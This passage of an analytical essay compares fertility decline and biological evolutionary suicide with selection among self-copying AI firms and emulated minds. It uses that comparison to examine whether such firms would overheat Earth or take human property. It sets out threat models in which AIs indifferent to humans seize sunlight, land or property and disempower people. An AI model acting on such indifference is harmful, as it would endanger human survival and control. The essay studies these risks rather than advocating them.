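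Imitation also seems to matter a lot. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner tried to predict the year in which each country's birth rate would start to fall. Income alone predicted it poorly, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit that is zero when a model explains nothing) of 0.08. Adding the number of countries where the fall had already begun raised this to 0.36. Countries influenced each other most when they were close in both geography and language. Transitions also became much faster, from an average of more than 150 years for those that began before 1870 to about 35 years for completed transitions that began between 1960 and 1990.

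Neighbors can also influence family size. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014), in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, studied 22 high-fertility communities in Poland. Families became smaller as the community's average education rose, and women's individual characteristics did not explain the pattern.

It is less clear why fertility keeps falling in countries that are already rich. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* concludes that short-term changes in prices or income can't explain it, and points to adults giving parenthood a smaller place in their lives. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that the cause is "modernity itself", because a society of large organizations and formal credentials makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They fitted trends for 236 countries and found that 219 point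 downward, with none leveling off. They add that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back toward 2.1.

### Low fertility as an evolutionary disequilibrium

Bostrom thinks the fall in birth rates is temporary. People who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. In rich countries, couples have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programs would keep any extra children alive. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our desires evolved in conditions that no longer exist and haven't yet adapted to the new ones. Wanting sex used to be enough to produce children, but contraception now lets people have sex without having children.

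If technology and society stayed as they are now, Bostrom expects that people would evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong dislike of birth control. Culture might raise birth rates before biological evolution does. He gives the example of the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposed birth control and whose women had nine children on average, according to a study from 1953. If one person in a million belonged to a group that tripled every generation while the rest of the population stayed the same size, the group would make up half of humanity in fewer than 13 generations, or about 380 years.

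The evidence is against the idea that a small family is a good evolutionary strategy because a few well-educated children go on to have more descendants than many poor ones. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) found that having fewer children helps each descendant get ahead but leaves fewer descendants.

### How heritable fertility changes population forecasts

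Selection can raise fertility only if children resemble their parents in how many children they have. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added this resemblance to the UN's population model. The UN assumed that fertility in countries past the transition would fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation, which farmers' advisers have long used to predict how fast a trait such as milk yield will change:

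Δf = (h²/g)·(θ − f)

Here f is the fertility rate and Δf is its change over five years. Heritability, h², is the fraction of the variation between people that is due to genes. Twin and family studies in modern populations mostly estimate the heritability of fertility at between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page used 0.3. The number of five-year steps in a generation, g, is 6. The last quantity, θ, is the size of the family that the average child comes from. It is larger than f because big families contain more children. If one woman has four children and another has none, the average woman has two, but every child comes from a family of four.

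Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent random events, so θ equals f + 1. The equation then reduces to Δf = 0.3/6 = 0.05, which means selection adds 0.05 children per woman every five years, or 0.3 per generation, whatever the initial fertility rate.

This has a large effect by the end of the century. In their median projection, world fertility in 2095–2100 is 2.21, compared with 1.82 in the UN's model, and Europe's is 2.46 instead of 1.83. World population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, and has less than a 5 percent chance of leveling off before then.

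The forecast has done badly so far. Between 2010 and 2023, selection at this rate should have raised fertility in a country like Finland by about 0.13, but it fell by 0.58. Part of the fall may come from women postponing births, which lowers the total fertility rate even if they eventually have as many children. Collins and Page also warned that their projection assumed no new cultural changes would reduce fertility, and said such changes were plausible.

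American survey data suggest that cultural change lowers fertility faster than selection raises it. In Bet On It's *American Fertility Still Runs in Families*, Caplan found that each extra sibling a person had predicted 0.073 more children in surveys from 1972 to 1998 and 0.094 more in surveys from 2000 to 2022. Doubling the later figure to count both parents gives about 0.19. If this replaced the 0.3 in the breeder's equation, selection would add roughly 0.19 children per generation. But Caplan also found that four years of cultural change more than cancel the effect of one extra sibling. At that pace, cultural change lowers fertility by at least 0.7 children per generation, almost four times as much as selection adds.

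This comparison is rough and doesn't show what will happen in the long run. A fall of 0.7 per generation must stop within a few generations, because fertility can't drop below zero, while selection can keep pushing fertility upward. But the link between parents' and children's family sizes may not keep growing stronger. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France the link was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s. Most earlier studies of rich countries had found a stable or rising link.

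#### A model of inherited preferences and copied lifestyles

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modeled both the fall in fertility and its recovery. In their model, people inherit a preference for small or large families from their parents but learn their way of life from the people around them. According to Colleran's review *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, 80 percent of the population starts with a preference for small families. At first everyone has a large family because there is no other way of life to copy. Once a low-fertility way of life appears, most people adopt it and fertility drops quickly. The minority who still prefer large families then have more children, pass on their preference, and eventually bring fertility back up.

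A simple example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose the 80 percent have 1.5 children per woman, the other 20 percent have three, and every child keeps the parents' preference. Assume also that two children per woman keep the population stable. Average fertility starts at 1.8. The first group shrinks by a quarter in each generation while the second grows by half, so the groups are the same size after two generations. Average fertility is then 2.25, and the population, which has shrunk by 10 percent, starts growing again.

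Kolk and colleagues also found, however, that fertility can stay low if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing. The last two centuries have arguably produced a steady supply, including women's paid careers and better contraception. Collins and Page suggest that very appealing virtual reality could be another. But each new lifestyle would have to attract people who had resisted all the earlier ones, and those people make up a growing share of the population.

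### Whether children stay in high-fertility groups

The recovery in this example depends on every child keeping the parents' preference. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022), Arenberg et al. show what happens when some children leave. If nobody joins the high-fertility group from outside, it grows only when

n·r > 1

where n is the number of daughters per woman in the group and r is the retention rate, the fraction of children who keep the group's way of life as adults. A group with three children per woman has n = 1.5, so it needs to retain more than two-thirds of them. The table continues the previous example, starting from a population of 100, and assumes that children who leave have small families from then on.

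| Retention rate | Change in the high-fertility group per generation | Population after 5 generations | Population after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +50% | 171 | 1,158 |
| 80% | +20% | 99 | 210 |
| 60% | −10% | 59 | 35 |

At 60 percent retention, the high-fertility group stays at exactly 20 percent of the population while the population gradually dies out. A researcher surveying it would find that children of large families tend to have large families themselves, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that growth was about to return.

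A high-fertility group may still shrink even if it attracts some recruits from outside. In one case that Arenberg et al. work through, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average and other women have 0.33. The group retains 80 percent of its own children and attracts 25 percent of everyone else's, but the population eventually shrinks by a little over 1 percent per generation.

The group's own birth rate may fall as well. Arenberg et al. looked at 48 mostly developing countries, with nearly 45 percent of the world's population, and found that fertility had declined in all but two. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a city, and found that fertility was falling in every group. In the United States, religious women still have more children than others, but completed family size fell by about 20 percent among both religious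 and other women between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. A 20 percent fall would take the group in the table from 3 children to 2.4, and it would then need to retain over 83 percent of its children to keep growing.

The retention argument is more convincing for beliefs than for genes. A woman who leaves a religious community takes her genes with her, so any genetic tendency toward large families spreads into the wider population instead of disappearing. But Vogl's *Aggregating the Fertility Transition*, which used data from 40 developing countries, found that family resemblance in fertility first helped birth rates fall and only later slowed the decline, so it doesn't always have the effect that Collins and Page expect.

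#### The historical record on recoveries

Geruso and Spears have looked for countries where fertility recovered. They use cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year have over their lives, because postponed births don't distort it. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026) quotes their finding that cohort fertility has dropped below 1.9 in 24 countries and has never returned to 2.1 in any of them. Romania once banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get. Births rose briefly, but women did not end up having more children over their lives.

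*Childless or Child-Fewer?* (Geruso and Spears, 2025) examines how much of low fertility comes from people who have no children. In Geruso and Spears's later work, childlessness accounts for 37 percent of the decline between women born in 1956 and women born in 1976 in the mostly rich countries with good records, but only 9 percent of the differences between Indian districts. Most of the decline comes from parents having fewer children, so a growing share of people who want to be parents wouldn't be enough to reverse it. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) concludes that low fertility is likely to persist for a long time.

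Hanson also doubts a quick reversal because of the historical record. In Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he finds it suspicious that selection should reverse the fall in fertility now, when it failed to do so during centuries of decline in ancient Greece and Rome. A researcher who co-wrote the heritability forecast replied there that anyone predicting a permanent decline must explain how culture could keep overcoming selection as its effects accumulate.

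British birth rates began their long fall in 1884, fewer than five generations ago, which is very little time for evolution. Selection may also change direction. A twin study that Bostrom cites found that university-educated women left 35 percent fewer descendants than women with little schooling, but Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect the more educated to have more children than the less educated in the future. Selection achieves little if it favors a trait for two generations and then works against it. Assadi similarly argues that technology changes institutions too quickly for the most competitive ones to take over. If technology eventually stopped changing, selection would have time to take effect.

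### What carries over to AI firms

Most of the reasons people began having fewer children don't apply to copying software. Parents pay to raise a child, but the child keeps the wages. The owner of an AI system keeps whatever a copy earns, so profit is reason enough to pay for one, even without a desire for descendants. Higher wages made children more expensive by making parents' time more valuable, but they make a copy more profitable. AI firms should therefore make more copies when wages are high, the opposite of the relationship that surprised Malthus's followers.

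The retention condition is also much easier for AI firms to meet. A firm whose line doubles each generation needs only half its copies to stay committed to growth, and one that makes ten copies needs only a tenth. Low human birth rates are therefore weak evidence that an economy of copies would stop short of subsistence wages.

Falling birth rates are better evidence that a widely shared preference can persist despite selection against it. In the example with 1.5 and three children, the group with small families halves in relative size every generation. If the restraint cost, c, is 1 percent, restrained firms halve in relative size only after their rivals have doubled 100 times. By that measure, selection against small families has been about a hundred times as strong as selection against such restraint. Small families have still spread almost everywhere, because people adopted them faster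 than selection could remove them.

Restraint could spread in the same way. At c = 1 percent, restrained firms would take over the economy if just 0.7 percent of unrestrained firms adopted restraint during each doubling and no restrained firm gave it up. At c = 10 percent, about 7 percent would have to adopt it.

But people copied small families because they benefited from them. A couple that stops at one child has more time and money than a couple with four, and the only disadvantage is having fewer descendants. A firm that cools its waste water before releasing it into a river is immediately poorer. Its rivals would have little reason to copy it unless their owners wanted to keep the river cool, or customers or the law penalized them for heating it.

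## Whether an economy of emulated minds would leave room for biological humans

Keeping Earth habitable could require AI firms to forgo most of the energy they might otherwise use while their industry stays on the planet, but less than a billionth of it once industry spans the solar system. The most dangerous time for humans is therefore likely to come early. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes such a time, when ems (emulated human brains) do nearly all the work and humans live on their investments. Hanson hopes that ems would leave human property alone because both groups would depend on the same laws. That is a decent reason to expect humans to keep their land and shares for a while, but it doesn't extend to the air, which nobody owns.

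### How waste heat limits growth on Earth

The energy that machines use ends up as heat, even the part that does useful work, and a planet has to get warmer to radiate more heat into space. Balbi and Lingam express this in a formula:

ΔT/T₀ = [1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S)]^(1/4) − 1

T₀ is the surface temperature without the extra heat, which for Earth is 288 kelvin, or about 15 °C. ΔT is the warming, Q is the heat machines release per square meter of the planet's surface, S is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square meter), and A is the fraction of sunlight the planet reflects (about 0.3). The fourth root appears because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature.

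Today Q is only about 0.04 watts per square meter, compared with 2.7 from human greenhouse gas emissions. Balbi and Lingam ask what happens if Q keeps doubling. Their first threshold is 6 °C of warming, which was enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide in one set of ecological models. Their second is 42 °C, at which the planet could start to lose its water. They also cite an estimate that 12 °C would make large areas too hot for humans and other placental mammals. As an illustration, the following table applies their formula to today's energy use.

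| Warming | Likely effect | Energy use compared with today | Doublings from today | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if energy use doubled monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Biodiversity collapses | 510 times | 9 | 310 years | 9 months |
| 12 °C | Large regions become too hot for humans | 1,050 times | 10 | 350 years | 10 months |
| 42 °C | Earth starts to lose its water | 4,300 times | 12 | 420 years | 12 months |

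Energy use has grown by roughly 2 percent a year on average since 1800. Balbi and Lingam count their 1,000-year limit, which assumes 1 percent growth, from the start of industrial growth. Energy use on Earth has already doubled about five times since then.

Better technology would delay these dates only slightly. Machines that released a tenth as much heat would allow about three more doublings. Solar panels on the ground heat the planet only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. But even perfect panels covering the whole Earth would warm it by about 27 °C, according to the formula, and would leave nowhere to grow food. Firms could also shade the planet to offset their heat, but after about 12.5 doublings they would have to block all sunlight to keep the temperature at its current level.

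### The cost of sparing Earth before and after industry leaves

Machines can work in places that would kill a human. Suppose firms could operate until Earth had warmed by 42 °C, while humans needed the warming to stay below 6 °C. The machines' limit allows 172 watts of waste heat per square meter and the human limit allows about 20, so sparing humans would mean giving up 88 percent of the energy.

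This is a loss of only three doublings, but once the world reaches the human limit, a firm that respects it can't increase its energy use on Earth. The restraint cost, c, is then close to 100 percent, while rivals that ignore the limit can still grow eightfold. The few percent of productivity that factories lose to environmental rules today is a poor guide to c in this situation.

The disadvantage of restraint nearly vanishes once firms collect sunlight throughout the solar system, because Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. If restrained firms gave up that fraction of their growth, their size relative to their rivals would halve once every 2.2 billion doublings, and the Sun's output can support only 44 doublings. Even if every site changed hands once a year after growth ended, restrained firms would take about ten billion years to fall from half the economy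 to 1 percent, which is longer than the Sun has left.

These figures assume that all the restrained firms share the cost and that firms value Earth only for its sunlight. A firm that owned a billionth of the solar system's energy and paid for Earth's sunlight alone would lose 45 percent of its income. Firms might also want Earth's rock and metal, since Earth contains about half the mass of the four inner planets. *On Eating the Sun* adds that the Sun holds the vast majority of the matter within four light-years, which makes it an attractive source of material for computers. If firms dismantled the Sun, someone would have to light and heat Earth artificially to keep it habitable. The firms could probably do so with a tiny part of the energy they had gained.

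The larger problem is that firms have to build their first launch sites and power stations on Earth, and they could overheat the planet before most of their industry had left. Balbi and Lingam suggest moving energy-intensive work to lifeless worlds, but they leave open whether a civilization would manage this in time.

### Why firms might refuse to pay even a tiny cost

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argued in 2024 that the size of the solar system offers humans no protection. The businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and 4.5 parts in ten billion of that is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he has no reason to. Superintelligent AIs that didn't care about humans would likewise have no reason to leave a gap for Earth in a shell of solar collectors. (A shell between Earth and the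 Sun would still pass on heat as infrared radiation, so Earth might stay warm, but crops would fail in the dark.)

Yudkowsky argues that humans couldn't count on buying sunlight with their work. He accepts the law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but points out that it doesn't guarantee anyone a living. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but many were sent to the glue factory because their work was worth less than their hay. A superintelligence could probably produce more with $77 worth of sunlight than humans could, so it would gain by keeping the light for itself.

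Some readers replied that AIs would love humans as children love their parents. Yudkowsky answers that this is a separate argument, because it relies on AIs caring about us, not on the solar system being large. He agrees that an AI that cared could keep humanity alive with very few resources. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

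In a world with many firms, a single firm that cared about biological humans might be enough to save them. If it owned a millionth of the solar system's energy, it could pay the others to leave Earth its sunlight with about 0.05 percent of its income. Yudkowsky's conclusion is therefore less secure in a competitive economy than under a single indifferent AI, provided the other firms honor the deal.

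Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that some AI would want all the sunlight. He expects this because companies earn more from AIs that pursue hard goals tenaciously, so they won't stop at easygoing ones. Competition also favors AIs that want more energy, since firms content with a few gigawatts stay small.

The comparison with Arnault overlooks that he pays $77 to people he doesn't care about whenever he owes it to them. Humans who already owned part of the solar system's industry wouldn't need gifts or wages as long as they kept what they owned. Most of Hanson's case for human survival is about whether they could keep it.

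### Where humans live in the em era

In Hanson's scenario, ems crowd into a few very dense cities to be close to one another. Cooling pipes fill roughly half of each city's volume, and may bring in icy slush and carry away near-boiling water. Hardware there could run equally hot. Humans live far from these cities. Their share of the world's wealth falls, but their total wealth rises quickly because the economy is growing so fast. Alexander's review of the book on Slate Star Codex, *Book Review* (2016), pictures these humans as an aging aristocracy that spends more on a cheeseburger than thousands of ems need for a comfortable life.

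The era lasts only a year or two. Hanson expects the economy to double about once a month, partly because today's factories can produce machines equal to their own in one to three months, and partly because each past era, from foraging to farming to industry, grew much faster than the one before. A typical em thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human, so two calendar years would seem like 2,000 years to it.

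The typical em would think so fast that a three-day flight to the Moon would feel like eight years, and Hanson expects such delays to strongly discourage space travel. The em economy would therefore mostly stay on Earth, where sparing humans is expensive.

If energy use doubled along with the economy, it would pass the 6 °C limit in nine months. If it grew only two-fifths as fast as output, as it did in 2025, it would double about five times in the first year and ten times in two years. Five doublings would warm the planet by less than half a degree, but ten would eventually warm it by about 12 °C. The oceans would delay some of the warming, perhaps until after the em era.

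Hanson expects ems to use hardware that needs much less energy than a human brain for the same amount of thinking, but he also expects them to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on hardware. More efficient hardware might then increase the number of ems instead of reducing the heat they produce.

In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says ems will leave the rest of Earth to humans "at least for a while." Packing ems into a few cities saves land but doesn't reduce the total heat, which warms the planet by about the same amount wherever the cities are.

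Caplan thinks this rate of growth is the least believable claim in the book. He argues in Econlib that resource shortages and even zoning rules would slow the economy, and he would be amazed if ems doubled today's growth rate. Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. Caplan answered in Econlib (2016) that doubling every month would mean overcoming bottlenecks at an ever faster pace. He is probably right that a month is too short, but humans would still face a limit. If energy use grew at about 6 percent a year, twice the present rate of economic growth, nine doublings would take about a century. Governments could do a great deal in that time, but hardly anything in the nine months that monthly doublings would take.

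### Why ems might respect human property

Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law to Values*, an early version of Hanson's legal argument, compares a world run by robots to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. A retiree wants friends there, low prices and protection from thieves, and has little reason to care how the locals answer questions about their values. Similarly, Hanson thinks humans should care mainly whether very capable robots obey the law. In the best case, robots settle disputes among themselves under the same law that protects humans.

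In *The Age of Em*, humans start out owning everything from which the em economy grows. People today don't kill retirees for their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone uses, and partly because retirees are their parents and friends. Ems might hesitate to do the same to humans for similar reasons. Hanson also expects ems to have retirees of their own, because minds would become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience. A retired em that runs slowly to save money would be in much the same position as a human, and would have good reason to oppose taking property from slow, rich people. Hanson recommends integrating human and em institutions, which should make it harder to separate human property from everything else.

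*AI Rights for Human Safety* uses game theory to make a similar argument about AIs in general. By default, humans and AIs each do best by disabling the other, even though conflict would harm both. The article proposes letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that peaceful trade becomes worth more to them than conflict. It argues that merely protecting AIs from needless harm would do little to make humans safer.

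#### How long the protection would have to last

Caplan's strongest objection is that so many generations of ems pass in a human year that, by his calculation, even a 0.5 percent chance of each generation seizing human property amounts to a chance of about 40 percent every human year.

His figure requires about 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed, with a new generation every 25 years of em experience, there would be 40 a year and the annual risk would be 18 percent, which is still far too high for anyone planning a retirement. For humans to have a 90 percent chance of keeping their property for 40 calendar years, the risk per generation would have to stay below about 1 in 15,000.

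The calculation assumes that every generation faces the same, independent risk. A legal system that had already lasted 100 generations would presumably be more stable than a new one, so the risk might fall over time. But 40 calendar years would be 40,000 years for the typical em, and no human legal system has lasted nearly that long.

Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope," which is different from telling readers not to worry, and that he can say little about what follows the em era. The second point removes much of the reassurance, since most humans alive when the era begins would expect to live for decades. Caplan is more optimistic about real ems than about the ems Hanson describes, because he thinks employers would select for docility.

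#### Whether the law could single out humans

Yudkowsky mentions the European settlement of the Americas as a case in which taking land was more profitable than trading with its owners. This precedent is troubling for Hanson's argument because settlers kept property fairly secure among themselves while taking land from people their courts treated differently. Em courts could tell biological humans from ems even more easily. Shared law would protect humans only if ems feared losing their own property next, or if ownership were so mixed that nobody could take from humans without hurting ems. Hanson's point about retirees helps with the first condition, and his advice about institutions helps with the second.

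Humans could also lose their property without any change in the law. A firm much cleverer than its customers could take a lot from them through small print, advertising and lobbying.

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers outcomes with many AIs and no single ruler. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to the book, he thinks that with strong property rights, capital would earn practically all income and humans who owned some would become very rich. But a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18* describes a possible later stage in which most humans are "idle rentiers" with tiny incomes, unable to afford the medicine and other technology around them. According to the guide, this is unlikely if humans own some capital, don't lose too much of it to theft or clever maneuvering, and don't multiply too quickly. Falling birth rates make the last condition look easy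 to meet for now, but avoiding large losses to clever maneuvering is much harder to rely on.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares human investors to the landowners of the industrial revolution. Factories were riskier than land but could earn much more, so industrialists who started with less soon became richer than the landowning class. British landowners mostly kept their estates but lost political power. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept the price of their grain high. Humans with a shrinking fraction of the world's wealth might similarly keep their shares and houses but lose control of environmental law.

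### Why owning land does not protect the air

Humans who keep their farms can still lose their harvests to the heat that em firms release on land the firms own. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2* raised the related worry that AIs that had to pay for everything they needed to survive might not let humans keep using air for free.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that modest savings and secure property rights could let many people's descendants survive among much richer neighbors. He concedes that those neighbors might outbid them for scarce goods such as prime sea views, and that this problem is smaller when people want different things. But humans and ems would both want to use Earth's limited capacity to shed heat, since humans would want to keep the planet cool and ems would want to run more machines.

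Suppose a government auctioned permits to release heat, up to the amount that would warm Earth by 42 °C. To hold the warming to 6 °C, humans would have to buy 88 percent of the permits and leave them unused. They might be able to afford this while they owned most of the economy, but hardly after their share had fallen to a few percent. But once industry had moved into space, owning a millionth of the economy would be enough to buy Earth's sunlight many times over.

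Caplan objects to calling humans marginal in this world. He thinks they would be wealthy and ultimately in charge, just as General Motors shareholders control the company without assembling cars. If so, human shareholders could order their firms to release less heat. But like Hardin's herdsmen, they would need a law that bound everyone. If lawmakers took six months to pass it, an economy that doubled monthly would grow 64-fold in that time, and the typical em lobbyist would have had 500 subjective years to work against the bill.

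Ems might also want a limit, to keep their cooling bills down, but they would probably set it well above the human one because their hardware can run near the boiling point of water.

### Whether ems would care about living things

A newly copied em would remember eating fruit and walking in the woods, and might have human relatives. That gives it more reason to care about the biosphere than an AI that had never had a body would have, although AI systems trained on human writing might share some of that concern. Hanson expects ems to feel grateful to humans but not to respect them.

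Hanson is less hopeful about nature. *Prefer Law to Values* says that people claim to care about wild animals but don't like them much. A reader objected that each generation of Americans since Theodore Roosevelt has given wildlife more protection. Ems might have less need for real forests, because they would spend their free time in beautiful virtual ones. Most of the wages in Hanson's economy go to copies of about 1,000 people chosen for their productivity, so how much ems cared about the living world would depend on the tastes of that small group, who could care much more or much less about it than the average person.

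Alexander doubts that human feelings would survive for long in such a competitive economy. He expects employers to adjust em minds with the equivalent of permanent stimulants, remove their interest in sex, and perhaps take control of their sense of reward. This would resemble what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. Alexander imagines a battery maker that replaces its workers, inventor and chief executive with software. Later, banks run by algorithms own the company and its customers are trucks that carry materials for other automated companies, so the economy keeps growing without serving anyone.

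In *Alexander on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that human traits are more useful than Alexander thinks. Workers who take breaks get more done, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love helps people form useful relationships. He therefore expects competition to favor repairing and reusing most of the human mind. He also thinks brains are too complicated to change much, so ems would keep their main human abilities but might lose some of their inclination toward art, sex or parenting.

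This argument defends friendship and curiosity fairly well, but concern for the biosphere less well. That concern looks more like an inclination than an ability, and it rarely makes anyone better at designing software. How quickly ems would lose it depends on how they acted on it. A team that refused to use power from plants that overheated the sea would pay more for electricity, so employers would make fewer copies of it. An em who only voted for a heat limit that applied to everyone would lose nothing to its rivals, so this kind of concern could last much longer.

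## Biological populations that evolve toward extinction

Selection can favor a trait until the population that carries it goes extinct, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. It is easy to produce in mathematical models, and cheating bacteria have wiped out whole laboratory populations. But microbes usually ruin something they need themselves, so destructive populations die out and less destructive ones can replace them. AI firms don't need breathable air, so selection would not eliminate the firms that destroyed it.

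### How a fatal trait can spread

Darwin believed that natural selection would never make a creature worse off. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013) quote him in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* to show how much biology has changed since. Much of that change comes from adaptive dynamics, a mathematical theory that connects evolution with population size.

The theory starts with a population of one type, the residents, whose numbers have settled. A few mutants then appear. As the mathematician Mats Gyllenberg explains, the mutants' invasion fitness is their long-run growth rate in the environment that the residents have made. If it is above zero, the mutants can spread and may replace the residents.

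The mutants' later effect on that environment isn't part of the calculation, because at first they are too rare to change it. Once they are common, the damage harms both types equally and gives neither an advantage, as with shared pollution between firms. The mutants then become the new residents of a poorer environment, and the next mutant only has to outgrow them.

### Soil microbes that stop making a shared enzyme

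Soil bacteria can't absorb most dead plant matter directly. They release enzymes that break it down into dissolved carbon, which any nearby cell can take up. In *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, Abs, Leman and Ferrière (2020) model cells that put a fraction φ of the carbon they absorb into enzymes and the rest into growth. A cell with a lower φ is a cheater, because it feeds on carbon that its neighbors' enzymes released.

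In a well-mixed patch of soil, a rare mutant that invests φ′ grows at the rate

(1 − φ′)·γ·V·d/(K + d) − δ

where d is the amount of dissolved carbon and V·d/(K + d) is the speed at which a cell absorbs it, which levels off at V when carbon is plentiful. γ is the fraction of growth carbon that ends up as new cell material, and δ is the death rate. The residents' enzymes affect the mutant only through d, which everyone shares. The mutant's own investment appears only in the factor (1 − φ′), so investing less always means growing faster, however scarce carbon has become.

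Suppose the residents put half their carbon into enzymes and their births just balance their deaths. A mutant that invests 45 percent has 55 percent left for growth, a tenth more than the residents have, so its births exceed its deaths by 10 percent. At the death rate that Abs and colleagues use, its line would double about every four years. After that line takes over, a mutant that invests 40 percent has a similar advantage, and investment keeps falling this way until the population makes too little enzyme to feed itself and dies.

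Abs and colleagues simulated a single patch with about ten cells, starting at φ = 0.5. In ten runs without mutation, the populations tended to last for the whole simulation of more than 11,000 years. In ten runs with mutation, most died out. Chance has a large effect in a population this small and sometimes allowed a more generous mutant to take over, but this rarely prevented extinction.

The cells in the model could survive indefinitely at φ = 0.5. They go extinct only because a slightly lower φ always gives a cell an advantage. The model therefore isolates the part of the argument about AI firms that people find hardest to believe, which is that selection alone can drive a population extinct.

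### Why the end is usually sudden

Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2000), in *Evolutionary suicide and evolution of dispersal in structured metapopulations*, proved that, in their model of a species scattered over many patches of habitat, a population cannot evolve to extinction by gradually becoming rarer. If the population's size falls smoothly to zero as a trait changes, selection close to the point of extinction pushes the trait back away from it.

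The rough reason is that when a population declines gradually, the residents just before the extinction point are so rare that the environment is almost the same as if the species were absent. A mutant type beyond that point can't sustain itself even when it has the habitat to itself, so it can't spread among a few residents either. Before a sudden collapse, the residents are still numerous, and a mutant can live on what they maintain, even though a population made up of such mutants would die out. The soil microbes fit the second case, because a few cells in a patch with hardly any enzymes would starve.

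Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, worked out exactly when evolutionary suicide occurs and found that it doesn't require a patchy habitat. A trait threshold beyond which the population suddenly collapses to extinction is not enough to cause it, since selection may be pushing the trait away from that threshold.

Parvinen and Dieckmann give an example that resembles Hardin's pasture. Consumers eat a food species that stops replacing itself when it becomes too sparse. A rare mutant consumer grows at the rate

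e·s′·N − m − k·C

where s′ is how intensively it harvests, N is the amount of food, e is the number of offspring it gets from each unit of food, m is its basic death rate, and k·C is the additional deaths from competition with C other consumers. Harvesting more intensively always pays. As the habit spreads, the stable state of the two populations moves closer to a tipping point, and when they meet, both populations crash. If the consumers don't compete directly (k = 0), the crash comes after a period of strong swings in numbers, which could serve as a warning.

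Although such extinctions are usually sudden, *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation* (Boldin and Kisdi, 2016) shows that some diseases can evolve in a way that gradually reduces their hosts, and therefore themselves, to nothing. This can happen with sexually transmitted diseases because hosts seek out partners even when few are left, so rarity doesn't protect them from infection. In some cases, the disease drives its hosts extinct by becoming milder. Infected hosts then live longer, so a larger share of the population is infected at any time, and births fall too low to replace deaths.

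The rule would not protect humans. Selection works against extinction as a population nears it only because the dying population is also the one evolving. If AI firms evolve while humans die, human numbers could fall smoothly to zero without changing which firms grow fastest.

### Cheaters that crash a population

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that preys on other microbes. When food runs out, its cells gather into mounds, where some become hardy spores and most die. The spores start the next generation when food returns.

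In 2001 and 2002 the biologists Fiegna and Velicer tested how well this system withstands cheating. *MyxoEE-2*, a page from Velicer's laboratory, describes the experiment. The biologists used three genetically different cheaters that lacked signals needed for making spores. These strains made few or no spores alone, but when mixed with normal cells they used those cells' signals and made more than their share. Each cheater began as 1 percent of a population, which then went through five cycles of growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation.

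Fiegna and Velicer reported four outcomes in 2003:

- Cheaters became common and stayed common, with little effect on the total population.
- Cheaters caused a severe crash, after which both types recovered and persisted.
- Cheaters died out after a crash, while the cooperators survived.
- The whole population died.

The last outcome is the closest that experiments have come to evolutionary suicide. Selection raised the cheaters' share from 1 percent, and their spread killed the whole population. But the researchers added the cheaters rather than waiting for them to evolve, and the other three outcomes show that cheating need not be fatal even when selection favors it.

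One cheater also mutated into a new kind of cooperator, which the researchers named Phoenix. It displaced the original cooperators, and the cheater it descended from could not exploit it.

Laboratory experiments may overstate how common cheating is. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* suggests that wild cells that have just come from a poor food supply may cheat less, or not at all.

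Cheaters can also leave a population alive but fragile. *Feedback between population and evolutionary dynamics* (2013) followed yeast through repeated cycles of growth and dilution. Cells with the gene SUC2, the cooperators, make an enzyme that digests sugar outside the cell. Cells without it, the cheaters, eat some of the product. Depending on their initial size and mix, populations either settled into a stable balance of the two types or collapsed. In the populations that collapsed, the cooperators' share was rising as the population died out. Cheaters also left populations unable to survive a rapid worsening of their environment.

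### Bacteria that poison themselves

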